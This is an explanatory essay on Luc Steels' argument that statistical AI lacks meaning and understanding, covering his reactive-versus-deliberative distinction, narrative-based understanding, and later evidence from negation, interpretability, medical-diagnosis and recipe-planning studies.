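# Luc Steels' argument that statistical AI lacks meaning and understanding

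## What does Luc Steels mean by meaning and understanding?

Luc Steels is a Belgian artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who argues that the dominant way of building AI leaves out meaning and understanding. Most current systems, including the language models behind chatbots, learn statistical patterns from large collections of data and use them to predict or complete new input. Steels grants that this works well for many purposes but thinks it falls short of human understanding. In his view, people understand a situation by building a model of it from categories that matter to them, connecting its events into a coherent account, and comparing that account with what they remember of earlier situations. He set out this argument mainly in papers and essays from 2020 onwards, and he concludes that AI without such understanding should not be used in decisions about people's lives.

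Steels came to AI from the study of language. In an interview titled *Luc Steels*, he recalls starting out in languages and literature in Antwerp and discovering AI through a linguistics course and a summer school in Pisa in 1972. By 1977 he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, was an adviser to him. He then helped the oil-services company Schlumberger build one of the first industrial expert systems, programs that encode a specialist's knowledge. In 1982 he started the AI laboratory of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), where he is now listed as emeritus professor (VUB, 2026). The laboratory worked on knowledge-based systems in the 1980s and small robots in the 1990s, and from the late 1990s Steels turned to the evolution of language. He also set up research with Sony in Paris and later joined an institute of evolutionary biology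 in Barcelona. Most recently he was scientific coordinator of MUHAI ("Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI"), an EU-funded project described in *Word of the month from MUHAI* by Venice International University (VIU), one of the partners.

### Two lines of research, and what both leave out

In *AI at a Crossroads*, Steels describes the history of AI as two lines. The essay appeared on the AI4Europe platform on 3 December 2020, and Steels posted it on the MUHAI blog on 21 January 2021.

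The numerical line began around 1950 with small robots. Grey Walter built two mechanical turtles that roamed a living room and found their own charging station, and Claude Shannon showed an electronic mouse that learned its way through a maze. These builders took their ideas from behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained competence by learned associations between stimulus and response. Their work led to the neural network, which consists of layers of simple units that each weigh numerical inputs and pass on a numerical output. A trainer supplies examples rather than programming the solution, and a learning algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the errors.

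Symbolic AI began around 1955 with Herbert Simon, Allen Newell, Minsky and John McCarthy, who wanted machines to prove theorems and play chess. They worked with symbolic structures, which are graphs with labelled nodes and links. To find a route through a city, for example, a program represents streets and landmarks as labelled nodes and searches for a chain of links from start to goal. Its researchers sided with cognitive psychology, which accepted complex models inside the head. A neural network learns by generalising from many examples, whereas a symbolic system is supposed to take in an instruction, or form a hypothesis and test it, so it may learn from a single case.

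After about 2010, more data and faster computers put numerical AI far ahead of symbolic AI. In *Personal Dynamic Memories are Necessary to Deal with Meaning and Understanding* (2020), Steels, a former student of Minsky, argues that both have always avoided meaning. Numerical AI descends from Shannon's theory of information, from which Shannon deliberately excluded meaning. It usually represents a word as an embedding, a list of numbers that records the contexts in which the word tends to occur. Steels calls this "only an indirect substitute" for what the word means. In symbolic AI, symbols have no systematic connection to the things they stand for, which is the symbol grounding problem. Symbolic AI also needs axioms, which nobody can write out in full for an open-ended domain because there are always more exceptions. Steels considers a hybrid of the two approaches the minimum and wants to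 go beyond it.

In the opening chapter of *Foundations for Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI*, by Blin, Morbiato and colleagues (2022), a volume he edited for the project, Steels also counts most of the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s as merely "reactive", the label he gives to neural networks. These systems too recognised a pattern and jumped to a solution as fast as their rules of thumb allowed. Much of the robotics of the early 1990s did the same, connecting sensing almost directly to movement. Steels had worked on expert systems and on such robots himself. Whether he considers a system reactive therefore doesn't depend on whether it uses neural networks or symbols.

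### Reactive and deliberative intelligence

Steels introduces the distinction with the unfinished sentence "Frank cannot come because his wife has tested positive for ...". Readers during the pandemic supplied "covid" without thinking. This is *reactive intelligence*, which relies on ready-made associations between patterns and responses. Steels compares it to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls system 1, which is fast and effortless. The association depends on what a person has encountered most often, and Steels remarks that ten years earlier "AIDS" or "Ebola" would have been the more common ending.

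*Deliberative intelligence*, which Steels compares with Kahneman's slow system 2, reaches an answer by building a model of the situation and reasoning with it. For Frank, the model might contain the facts that he was due at a meeting, that covid is infectious, that husbands and wives usually live together, and that contacts of an infected person have to stay at home. One can use these facts to explain why his wife's test keeps Frank away, and to work out whether he could come if the meeting were in Australia and he had spent the past month there while his wife stayed in the Netherlands. Steels calls a model *rich* when it has enough detail to support answers, explanations, predictions and what-if questions.

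Both routes end in the same word here, so it is impossible to tell from the finished sentence which one produced it. Further questions can distinguish them, as can a sentence whose most frequent ending isn't the one that makes sense. In Steels' other example, Lise is even happier soon after her marriage because she has tested positive for something. "Covid" is the more frequent ending, but "pregnancy" makes more sense.

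Steels wants to keep both modes, because building a rich model takes fast pattern recognition to pick out features and fetch relevant memories, and slow inference to fill the gaps. He also distinguishes understanding from reasoning. Logic programming and similar techniques can draw conclusions very well, but only after someone has stated the whole problem in logical form. Steels calls this preparatory step understanding. On this view, a program may reason flawlessly without understanding anything, because a person did the understanding while writing the axioms.

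### Meaningful models, narratives and memory

A rich model can still draw irrelevant distinctions, so Steels also requires it to be *meaningful*, a notion he takes from the communication theorists Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson. A model is meaningful if its distinctions are relevant to the agent's own interactions with its environment. Red and green are meaningful in traffic because red means stop and green means go. The exact wavelengths hardly matter. Perceived colour shifts with the surrounding light, and the green lamp in Japan is rather blue, because Japanese long had one basic word, *ao*, for green and blue. The legal category "adult" depends even less on appearances. The threshold is usually 18 but 16 in Scotland, and in Belgium people can legally become adults earlier by marrying or having a child.

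Steels infers from these cases that nobody could learn human categories from observation alone. The cases support a slightly weaker claim, that the boundary can't be found in a lamp's spectrum or a person's face. Steels also says, following Wittgenstein, that people define such distinctions and pass them on through language. Written language is data too, so a system might learn the convention from text, though the traffic light example doesn't settle whether it can.

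*Understanding* is the process of building a meaningful rich model and linking it to background knowledge, memories of similar situations and observed facts. This definition doesn't require consciousness or a biological brain, so a machine could in principle understand. For physical tasks, such as a robot working in a kitchen, Steels calls the model a digital twin. When people and their purposes are involved, he calls it a *narrative*, meaning a coherent account of an experience that links events, actors, causes and motives from some perspective. Scholars of narrative distinguish the facts, the viewpoint that organises them and the telling, and an agent may have the first two without the third. Steels thinks a perspective is unavoidable because most categories depend on the observer. For example, one person may see a gesture as aggressive when the person who made it was defending herself.

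Steels says that agents store past narratives in a *Personal Dynamic Memory*, an idea that draws on the AI researcher Roger Schank's work in the 1980s. This memory may keep some of the original sights and sounds, but it mostly holds interpretations. Old narratives guide how an agent interprets a new experience, and the new experience can change how the old ones are stored. Ordinary computer memory, by contrast, keeps what it receives unchanged. The memory is personal because it grows from each agent's own history, and Steels expects future AI systems to frame the same events differently from one another and from us.

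### The restaurant picture

Steels' worked example, in 2020 and again in 2022, is a poster of a restaurant that French and Belgian schools once used to teach children about daily life. A man and a child sit at a table on the right, and the child is showing a plate to a waitress who arrives with chicken and potatoes. The table also has an empty chair with a napkin hanging over it and a plate and cutlery in front of it. A door elsewhere in the room is marked "lavabo", which Steels translates as "toilet". A viewer who is asked whether anyone is missing will answer that a third person, probably the child's mother, has been sitting there and has gone to the toilet while the family waits for its food. The viewer can also predict that she will come back, sit down and eat.

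The picture does not show the mother. The viewer infers her from what they know about restaurants, families and bodily needs, and the inference can be wrong. The chair, cutlery and napkin make it very likely that somebody has left the table, but identifying that person as the mother is a guess based on knowledge of families, and an aunt would fit just as well. Steels' account allows for such errors. He expects memory to contain *schemas* (also called frames), which are stock patterns for situations such as a restaurant visit, with roles to fill and default assumptions. He notes that the defaults sometimes override what is in plain view.

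Steels divides what people find in an experience into levels of meaning, adapted from the art historian Erwin Panofsky. Beneath these levels is a base of lines, colours and textures. Steels does not go through the poster level by level, but its details fit the levels fairly easily.

| Level of meaning | What it covers | In the restaurant picture |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Events, actors and objects, and how they relate in space, time and cause | A waitress brings chicken to a table with an empty chair |
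| Expressional | Goals, motives and states of mind | The child wants food; the man looks content |
| Social | Relations between the actors and their place in a community | Father and child, waitress and customers |
| Conventional | Cultural or historical context that one has to learn | "Lavabo" on a door marks the toilet |
| Intrinsic | The ultimate motive behind an image, a text or an action | Schools wanted to teach children about daily life and how to talk about it |

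For contrast, Steels shows the output of Google's Cloud Vision service, which marked the regions of the poster that contain people. Image labelling in 2020 could also name some of the objects with fair accuracy. These labels cover part of the factual level, but not what the waitress is doing and why, what the child wants, or why anyone drew the scene. The comparison is weak evidence about AI in general, since it concerns one picture and one commercial service that wasn't designed to answer such questions. It is more useful for showing what Steels would expect a machine that understands pictures to be able to answer.

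### Why the question is practical

Steels connects meaning and understanding to *human-centric AI*, which works with people and extends their abilities. The European Commission made it a goal of its strategy in 2020. Steels writes that such a system has to explain its decisions, take advice, and recognise what its users are trying to do, and he thinks each of these depends on meaning. An explanation helps only if it gives reasons in categories that people find relevant, which a list of influential numbers does not do. To take advice, a system has to understand an instruction and apply it to the next case, as McCarthy proposed in 1958. Unusual cases are also difficult for systems that decide on statistical grounds, because they will always meet outliers and can use only the features that somebody thought to record for training.

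In *AI at a Crossroads*, Steels applies this to decisions on parole, social housing, credit and job interviews. A legal AI system built with deep learning compares a new case with the way courts handled earlier ones. It has no explicit notion of the law, so it cannot justify its decision in terms that would stand up in court. A symbolic system can cite the rule, but applying a rule requires interpretation, which relies on empathy and common sense, and programmers find those very hard to write down. A human judge tries to understand the offender's circumstances and motives, and a good recruiter looks past the keywords in a CV to form a picture of the applicant as a whole. Steels does not object to a black box that controls a complex technical device, but he concludes that as long as AI cannot construct the narratives that a judge or recruiter does, "we should not throw AI into society for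 applications that touch on human life."

In Blin and colleagues, Steels cites the Dutch child-benefits scandal as an example of actual harm. The tax agency pushed many families into poverty, and the government fell. The scandal is weaker evidence than he needs, because by his own account an overzealous agency was at fault along with its machine learning, and the agency might have been just as overzealous with a system that understood narrative well.

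His demands had been more modest a few years earlier. In March 2017 he and the Spanish AI researcher Ramon López de Mántaras organised a meeting in Barcelona where, according to Biocat's *Global experts agree on declaration for proper use and development*, the invited experts drafted a manifesto. Steels and López de Mántaras (2018) reprint the text in *The Barcelona declaration for the proper development and usage of artificial intelligence*. The manifesto calls for European investment in AI, honesty about its limits, and an agency to test systems before they are widely used. It also demands that AI systems identify themselves as AI, that clear rules constrain autonomous systems, and that societies keep teaching human expertise.

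The point closest to Steels' later argument is accountability. The signatories wanted an AI to be deployed only if the people its decisions affect, over a loan or parole for example, could get an explanation in language they understand and challenge it with reasoned arguments. A system that could give and defend its reasons would have met this 2017 condition, however it worked internally. Later, in *AI at a Crossroads*, Steels also required the system to be able to make sense of the person whose case it decides.

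## Are systems trained on statistics only reactive?

Steels' objection to AI in courts and job interviews rests on a claim about how current systems work. He thinks that training on statistical patterns can produce only reactive intelligence. He spreads the argument over several pages of his chapter in Blin and colleagues, but it comes down to roughly this:

1. Developers train neural networks on a prediction task, such as supplying the next word of a text or the label of an image.
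2. A network trained in this way acquires associations between patterns and responses. It can handle variations on its examples as long as they stay within the statistical distribution of the training data.
3. Associations, however many, do not add up to a rich model of a situation.
4. Without a rich model, a system fails on unusual cases and cannot explain its answers in terms that people find relevant.
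5. So systems trained on statistics are reactive, and they will stay unreliable outside familiar territory.

The sentences about Frank and Lise illustrate the argument. A system that relies on frequency correctly completes Frank's sentence with "covid", but it would give the same answer for the newly married Lise because it lacks the knowledge about marriage and children that makes "pregnancy" the sensible ending.

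The weakest step in the argument is the one from prediction to association. A prediction task determines which outputs count as successes, but not how the network arrives at them. Many texts describe happy newlyweds, and a network that kept track of who is happy and why might predict the sentences in those texts better than one that counted word strings. Training a network to predict could therefore produce something like a model, or it could produce a more elaborate association from "marriage" and "happy" to "pregnancy" without a model. The example doesn't show which of these happens in a real network, because it only describes what a frequency counter would do.

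### The robin that is not a bird

Steels cites BERT, a Google language model that learned to fill in missing words, as evidence about real systems. BERT completes both "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ..." with "bird". Steels thinks it does so in both cases because the words often occur together. He concludes that BERT does not understand the sentence, and he draws the same conclusion about GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

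Steels predicts that BERT's lack of robustness "will not improve with more data or with a better induction algorithm". He thinks knowledge derived from data alone has limits in principle. He also thinks the analyses a system has to learn often can't be observed, so the forms of sentences would not reveal their meanings. His prediction is easier to test than this claim about form and meaning, which could be true even if every model handled the robin example correctly.

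For a while, the evidence supported Steels' argument. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises work by Truong and colleagues, who found in 2023 that larger models could be less sensitive to negation than smaller ones, and that only training on instructions helped. The paper also reports that accuracy varied dramatically depending on whether a negation was written as a prefix, such as "un-", or as the separate word "not", even though the meaning was the same.

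Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested recent models on a much larger scale. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, such as "What is the capital of Spain?", inserted a negation, and checked whether the answer changed. The eight models repeated their original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 52% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. The questions covered facts, logical reasoning and pictures, so the fault isn't limited to one kind of task.

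These figures count against the view that language models simply understand what they read, but they don't bear out Steels' prediction either. Among the three Gemma 3 models from Google, the rate of repetition falls from 61% in the smallest to 53% in the next and 37% in the largest. Size isn't the same as data, but Yoon and colleagues also devised a new training objective that requires a larger shift in the model's preferences the more confident its original answer was. This reduced the fault and damaged the model's other abilities less than standard fine-tuning did. A new training objective is very close to "a better induction algorithm". Steels was therefore wrong if he meant that the fault would not diminish, though he has been right so far if he meant that it would not disappear.

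Even that needs some care, because neither Luna nor Sonnet 5 is its maker's strongest model, and a model that writes out its steps before answering has another chance to account for the "not".

Models' results on negation are very different when the problem comes with explicit rules. Something left unstated can be read as false, as when a train is missing from a railway timetable, or as unknown, as when a medical record doesn't mention an allergy. In *Not What You Meant*, Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues (2026) told models which reading to apply and gave them generated problems whose answers a logic solver had certified. Two frontier models scored 100% on the main test set. The strongest open model scored 59% to 74%, depending on the reading, and every open model was sensitive to the order of the rules in more than half of the cases where the order made no logical difference.

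It is hard to see how ready-made associations could give a perfect score on generated logic problems. Steels might reply that this is reasoning and not understanding, since somebody has already stated the problems in logical form. That would be a fair use of his distinction, but he would be defending only the claim that the systems lack understanding, and giving up the claim that they are merely reactive.

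### Hallucination

After the release of ChatGPT, Steels put more weight on *hallucinations*, the false or senseless statements that language models produce in convincing prose. According to the organiser's summary of his February 2023 talk in Morocco, *Promises and limitations of Contemporary AI*, he was concerned about errors and misinformation in texts from conversational AI, and he advocated combining a knowledge-based approach with data-driven AI. In the abstract of his May 2024 talk *ChatGPT: What now?*, he granted that the power of the method is undeniable but called generative AI "inherently untrustworthy and unreliable" because of its hallucinations. In 2026 he told VUB, for *Should universities gain greater control over AI research*, that hallucinations are "built into the technology itself". He expected another period of disappointment, like the one after the expert systems of the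 1980s.

His view is understandable, because a system that has learned to continue a text plausibly may do so whether or not the result is true. The negation study adds a reason for distrust, because the models repeated the wrong answer more often when they had been more confident in the original one. A user therefore can't treat a model's confidence as a sign that it has understood the question.

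But the claim that hallucination is "built in" is hard to test. A falling rate of hallucination would not refute it, and neither would a model that looks up facts before it answers, since Steels could say that the fault is still there and something else compensates for it. A more serious problem is that hallucination doesn't separate reactive from deliberative intelligence. On Steels' own account, a viewer who infers the missing mother in the restaurant picture has built a rich model, and that viewer may still be wrong. Steels would have to show that language models make false statements because they have no model of the situation, rather than a faulty one, and he can't do that by counting false statements.

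### Unusual cases

The argument makes its clearest prediction about unusual cases, where no ready-made answer exists. An open problem in mathematics is a strong example, because nobody has yet written down a solution. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which the mathematician Gil Kalai (2026) discussed in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False...*. According to the conjecture, a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron, the counterpart of a solid such as a cube. The disproof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a proof.

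Lean guarantees that the proof is correct but doesn't show how the model found it. Still, Steels lists theorem provers among the achievements of deliberative AI, so it would be odd to call the same work reactive because a system trained on data now does it.

Steels can partly answer this objection by distinguishing closed worlds, such as checkers, from open ones. In a closed world, the rules are fixed, the inputs are unambiguous, and enough computing power can make the search for a solution manageable. Mathematics is arguably closer to a closed world than to the open world of daily life.

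Medical diagnosis is a harder case for him, since he names it as a task that needs understanding. The doctor's information is almost always incomplete, further tests may be uncertain, costly or risky, and diseases change. Steels returned to diagnosis in "De vloek van Turing" ("The curse of Turing"), his essay in Nowotny, Van Hoyweghen and Vandewalle (2023), *AI als aanjager van verandering*. There he attributes the failure of IBM's Watson Health system to the unusual cases that doctors constantly face. These cases follow no standard pattern, need deeper models, and hardly appear in the data developers use to test their systems.

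*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a study that tests something close to this. Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The system did about equally well on both kinds of case, and its lead was larger on the very hard ones, where Steels would have expected a statistical method to fail.

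Simulated cases are tidier than real ones, and generalists would normally refer a very hard case to a specialist. These are good reasons to doubt that the system could take over a hospital ward, but much weaker reasons to think that it merely matches symptoms to stock answers.

These results also bear on a remark that Steels made in 2022 about artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches or surpasses people at all kinds of tasks. He wrote that those who think it is close underestimate human intelligence, overestimate the state of AI, or both. People have perception, movement, language, mental simulation and memory "under one roof", he argued, and building anything similar would be an enormous challenge. He may be right about people, but his remark has proved a less reliable guide to what AI would soon be able to do, although he gave no date.

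### Looking inside the network

Steels would not accept test scores as an answer. In the 2023 essay he objects to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge takes it for a human, because it rewards deception. People readily attribute beliefs and intentions to pets and cars, so they are poor judges of whether a machine is intelligent. Steels thinks only knowledge of the machine's internal mechanisms can settle the question. He believes he knows enough about ChatGPT's mechanisms to say it has no access to the meaning of a text, since its output rests entirely on predicting the next word.

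The standard is reasonable, but Steels doesn't keep to it. He concludes that BERT doesn't understand because it gave a wrong answer, which is judging it by its performance. If failures count against a system, successes on unusual cases must count in its favour. Also, "it predicts the next word" describes the network's output, not how the network produces it. Steels warns against a similar mistake in the same essay. Once programs could play chess or schedule trains, people decided that these tasks had never required intelligence. He compares this to denying that organisms are alive because we understand their biochemistry.

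He also writes that nobody can open the black box, because its billions of parameters have no clear human interpretation. But researchers in *interpretability* study what goes on inside neural networks, and they have worked out a little of it.

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined sentences similar to the one about the robin. They gave six open models openings such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ..." and compared the scores each model assigned to a right and a wrong ending. The right ending scored higher in only 45% to 58% of the negated sentences, which is close to chance. Yet in at least 95% of cases, inserting the negation moved the scores in the right direction, though often not far enough to put the right ending ahead.

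To find out why, Zhou and colleagues disabled parts of the networks. A language model has a stack of layers, and attention modules in each layer carry information from earlier words to later ones. Disabling these modules in the later layers raised accuracy on negated sentences to between 64% and 69%. The modules had been promoting words that commonly go with the concept, such as "frog" after "amphibian", regardless of the "not". In the middle layers of two models, the researchers found other modules that combine "not" with the concept it applies to. For "not gas", these modules promote words for solids and liquids. They found evidence of this in more than 80% of the examples.

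Steels was therefore largely right about how the models fail. They have a shortcut based on association, and it often determines their output. But he was wrong to treat that shortcut as the whole mechanism.

Yoon and colleagues examined the inner workings of four models and reached a less favourable conclusion. Research suggests that people first retrieve the original meaning and then use it to work out what to exclude. In the models, negation weakens the retrieval of "Madrid", keeps the information that the answer should be a city, and promotes a favoured candidate such as "Paris". The models never use "Madrid" to decide what to rule out. If its retrieval isn't weakened enough, the model outputs "Madrid" anyway. It also tends to fail when the favoured candidate is itself the answer to exclude, as "Paris" would be in a question about France.

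The two studies reach different conclusions about how far a network works out the meaning of a negated phrase, which may be partly because their questions differ. "Not a gas" leaves a few natural alternatives, and a network can easily have a concept that covers them, whereas "not Madrid" leaves every other city in the world.

Neither study demonstrates the rich model Steels asks for, which would include actors, causes and motives. Working out "not a gas" takes only a little composition. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) comes closer, with evidence of internal components that help process narrative, though they only partly match the distinctions of narrative theory. But the work on negation is enough to show that we can't infer what a network contains from how it was trained, since training on prediction gave these models both the shortcut and the mechanism that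 competes with it.

### Are reasoning models the hybrid Steels asked for?

Reasoning models learn to write out intermediate steps before they answer. They may set out the facts of a problem, try an approach, identify a mistake and start again, much as Steels describes deliberation. These steps seem to make it easier to see what a system is doing, but they are also output, and they are evidence of deliberation only to the extent that the answer depends on them. A model could write that it must exclude Madrid and still arrive at "Paris" by the route that Yoon and colleagues describe. The steps are useful as explanations only to the same extent, since a judge or a patient needs the reasons that actually led to the decision.

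If a reasoning model's answer does depend on its written steps, Steels would do better to say that the model is the hybrid he asked for than to insist that it is reactive. In Blin and colleagues, he already describes AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a mix of the reactive and deliberative modes, in a tradition he traces to Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program. Such systems train their fast responses on the results of slow deliberation, and they fall back on deliberation when they have no ready-made pattern. He calls it "a safe bet" that the future lies in a combination of this kind. On this reading, a reasoning model's quick predictions supply each step, and the written text gives it room to deliberate.

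Ann Dooms, a co-author of Steels' 2026 book, says something similar about the AI systems that won gold at mathematics olympiads. She told VUB that a language model can propose a method from patterns in solved exercises while formal calculations verify it. Dooms doesn't think this amounts to human understanding, and she points out that human contestants need far less training and computing power. Steels may not share these views.

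Steels has used a language model in his own work. For the 2025 Biennale in Venice, he and the physicist Takashi Ikegami presented an android. Ca' Foscari University of Venice describes its design in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Consciousness* (2025). The android includes a language model and several software agents for functions such as vision, choosing actions and managing dialogue. The agents exchange messages, store memories and reach decisions by argument, all in ordinary human language. Because this was an art installation, it is better evidence of what Steels considers worth trying than of how well the design works.

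Anyone who defends Steels by calling reasoning models hybrids concedes a good deal. AlphaGo's programmers built its search procedure by hand, whereas a reasoning model learns to deliberate through further training. In 2022 Steels expected the ingredients for deliberation to include knowledge graphs (large databases of linked facts), precise grammars and symbolic learning. He also rejected the view that big data and statistical training would be enough for most economically valuable applications. If reasoning models are hybrids, then training supplied much of what he thought would have to come from elsewhere, and a system trained on statistics is not necessarily reactive.

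The concession doesn't vindicate the older symbolic methods either. Bao and colleagues found that handing the reasoning to a separate logic solver only partly closed the gap for open models. One would expect this if much of the difficulty lies in stating the problem correctly, which is the step Steels calls understanding.

Steels can also appeal to the rest of his definition. A reasoning model may describe Frank's situation in detail and work out what would follow if Frank had spent the month in Australia, but Steels could still ask whether the distinctions it draws matter to its own interactions with the world, and whether it can connect Frank's case with anything in its own past.

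## Can a machine build narratives and remember them?

From October 2020 to March 2025, Steels and his partners in MUHAI tried to build machines that construct and store narratives. One of their main test cases was cooking, where recipes are short and leave out most of what a cook has to know.

### Why a recipe is hard to understand

Suppose a recipe includes the instruction "put the lid on the pan", although no earlier line has mentioned a lid. A cook understands it because she knows things the text leaves out, namely that pans often have lids, that "the pan" is the one she has just put on the stove, and that its lid is probably in the cupboard. *The Proof is in the Almond Cookies* (Van Trijp, Beuls and Van Eecke, 2024) gives similar examples. "Put two eggs in a bowl" doesn't specify which eggs or which bowl, or that the cook should crack the eggs and throw away the shells. The paper's recipe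 for almond cookies first mentions "the dough" in its fifth instruction, and no earlier line explains that the butter, sugar and flour have turned into dough.

In *An Experiment in Measuring Understanding*, Steels, Verheyen and van Trijp (2022) think that in most real situations the information is fragmentary, ambiguous and uncertain, and so is every source of knowledge that might help to complete it. The world is also open. An ingredient may be missing, or the cooking may not go as the recipe describes, so the cook's model has to support a change of plan.

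A further difficulty is what philosophers of interpretation call the *hermeneutic circle*. A reader has to understand the parts to understand the whole, and the whole to understand the parts. What "the lid" refers to depends on what is happening in the recipe, which the reader works out from lines like the one that mentions the lid. Steels and his co-authors conclude that understanding has to spiral. A reader forms a hypothesis about the whole from a few parts, uses it to interpret more parts, corrects it, and continues until *narrative closure*, when the important questions have answers.

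They use this to argue against pipelines, in which one program finishes its work and hands the result to the next. This is a good argument against software that completes a grammatical analysis before it considers meaning, but a weaker one against language models, whose layers repeatedly revise the representation of each word using the words before it. The hermeneutic circle requires information to flow through a system in a certain way, and a learned system might meet that requirement as well as a hand-built one.

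### How a narrative network works

Steels' group represents the process of understanding as a *narrative network*, a graph that grows as the system reads. A question is a variable, such as "?bowl-1" for a bowl the system has not yet identified. The system answers the question by binding the variable to an entity, which is a particular object, event or concept, such as bowl number 75 in the kitchen. It also records how certain the binding is.

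Frames connect the two. The frame for a bowl has slots for its contents, its size, its cover and whether anyone has used it. Each empty slot is a new question, and some slots have default values that serve as provisional answers. Frames also contain procedures that calculate one value from others, and they inherit slots from more general frames. For example, the frame for a bowl inherits its cover slot from the frame for coverable containers. *Quantifying the contribution of different knowledge sources in narrative-based text understanding* (Steels and Verheyen, 2022) mentions a frame for a cooking pot that records whether the pot should have its lid on. A network with such a frame could handle the missing lid quite easily, because the frame would have a slot for it before the recipe mentioned one.

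Steels and Verheyen trace what happens when their system reads "Beat the butter and the sugar together until light and fluffy". By then the simulated kitchen contains one bowl with 226 grams of softened butter and another with 116 grams of sugar. Four sources of knowledge contribute:

1. **Language.** The grammar matches the sentence to a pattern with an action, two objects and a result ("together"). From this the system builds a small plan: tip the butter into an empty bowl, add the sugar, and beat. The pattern also implies that what the cook should beat is the butter and the sugar, so several questions merge into one.
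2. **Ontology.** This is the stock of frames. The frame for beating adds questions that the sentence leaves open, such as which tool to use, which container, and when to stop. The default tool is a whisk.
3. **Discourse memory.** The word "the" in "the butter" triggers a search among the things that the recipe has recently mentioned or produced. The search finds the softened butter in its bowl rather than the rest of the butter in the fridge.
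4. **Mental simulation.** The system carries out the plan in a rough model of the kitchen, which can represent a full bowl without calculating how full it is. The simulation produces a mixture, and later sentences can refer to it.

The order is only for explanation. For example, the system already consults the discourse memory while it parses a sentence, and the simulation after one sentence supplies entities that the system needs to parse the next.

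### What the almond-cookie experiment measured

Steels and colleagues counted 337 questions that the system generated and 284 answers that it found while working through the whole cookie recipe. Steels and Verheyen then reported a second run on the same recipe, in which the system answered all 344 questions.

| Source of knowledge | Questions, Steels and colleagues | Answers, Steels and colleagues | Questions, Steels and Verheyen | Answers, Steels and Verheyen |
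|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 159 | 77 | 159 | 47 |
| Discourse memory | 37 | 25 | 31 | 62 |
| Mental simulation | 0 | 80 | 1 | 120 |
| Ontology | 141 | 102 | 153 | 115 |
| Total | 337 | 284 | 344 | 344 |

A two-page version, *An Experiment in Measuring*, gives only the figure of 165 questions, which comes from a run on the first few ingredients and the first two instructions.

The second run gives some support to Steels' view of language. The recipe's wording raised 159 questions but answered only 47 of them. Simulation answered 81 and discourse memory 31.

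The count measures how far the system has completed a model by the standard of its own frames, which may not amount to understanding. Every slot a programmer adds can create another question, so a system with a cruder ontology would produce fewer questions and might answer all of them more easily. A wrong answer also counts as much as a right one.

In the first run, Steels and colleagues considered closure reached because the desired cookies were on the baking tray, although 53 questions about what to do with the used bowls remained open. They acknowledge that the system lacked the common-sense knowledge that someone has to take the tray out of the oven and let the cookies cool. No frame contained a question about this, so the count of open questions did not include it.

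Steels and colleagues suggest other measures, including how many disconnected pieces remain in the network and how many entities have no link to the real world. These would reveal more about a model's quality, but they too depend on what the network already contains.

The experiment involved one recipe and no robot, and the researchers designed every frame by hand. They did not give the same task to a learned system. The experiment shows that the parts can work together on a text the researchers chose, but we can't tell from it whether this way of understanding recipes is better than any other.

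### From one recipe to thirty

The later cookie paper describes the language side in more detail. Van Trijp and colleagues wrote 40 basic cooking operations and a grammar of 56 constructions, each pairing a linguistic form with a meaning. They treat the meaning of an instruction as a plan that a robot could execute. The operations can run in more than one direction. If a human cook has already measured out the sugar, the system can use the operation for fetching sugar to check the amount against the recipe. This would be useful in a kitchen assistant, and it follows naturally from treating understanding as the completion of a model.

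They call hand-coding "a necessary first step" and leave the learning of such grammars to future work. But they also describe a benchmark that Jens Nevens and colleagues released in 2024, with 30 English recipes, a correct plan for each, and a kitchen simulator. Its scores include how closely a system's plan matches the correct one, how many of the recipe's goals the system achieves, and how close the finished dish comes to the intended one. This addresses the worst fault of counting questions, because people have decided the right answer in advance. Language models could be tested on the same benchmark, and that comparison would be much more informative than anything in the cookie papers.

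MUHAI's books gradually moved away from kitchen tasks. Steels edited the first, *Foundations for Meaning and Understanding in Human-centric AI*, which surveyed what understanding means in fields from neuroscience to history. He and Robert Porzel edited the second, *Narrative-based Understanding of Everyday Activities* (2024), which lists generative AI among the technologies it covers. The third, *Narrative-based Understanding of Society* (2025), applies the approach to demography, social media and art.

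Inès Blin, who worked on the project's knowledge graphs, makes the clearest use of language models in her doctoral thesis, *Narrative Understanding with Knowledge Graphs* (2026). She builds graphs of events and adds them to the models' prompts, which makes their answers to questions more accurate while keeping them concise. However, she also found that overly complex narrative elements could make performance worse. Her results support Steels' claim that explicit narrative structure is useful, though here it aids a statistical system.

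### Language models in the kitchen

Other researchers have given recipes to language models directly. *Real-World Cooking Robot System from Recipes Based on Food State Recognition* (2024) is a good comparison because it uses a physical robot. The system gives a language model three recipes with their translations into a fixed set of cooking functions, and the model then translates new ones. A conventional planner adds the basic actions that the recipe leaves out. The system uses three examples to translate recipes, whereas van Trijp and colleagues wrote 56 constructions, but its planner still depends on explicit rules about actions and their effects.

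A harder test shows why those rules matter. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked six language models to write complete plans, without feedback, for 100 cooking tasks in a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 17% of its plans free of errors, compared with 13% for GPT-5.4 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.6. None of these is its maker's latest model.

A robot would notice many of the errors at once, such as an attempt to pick something up with full hands. Others stay hidden until it is too late to fix them. In one example, a robot slices raw chicken on a board, cooks it, and then prepares salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action succeeds, but the salad is unsafe to eat. Hidden errors of this general kind occurred in 29% of Claude Opus 4.6's plans and 56% of GPT-5.4's.

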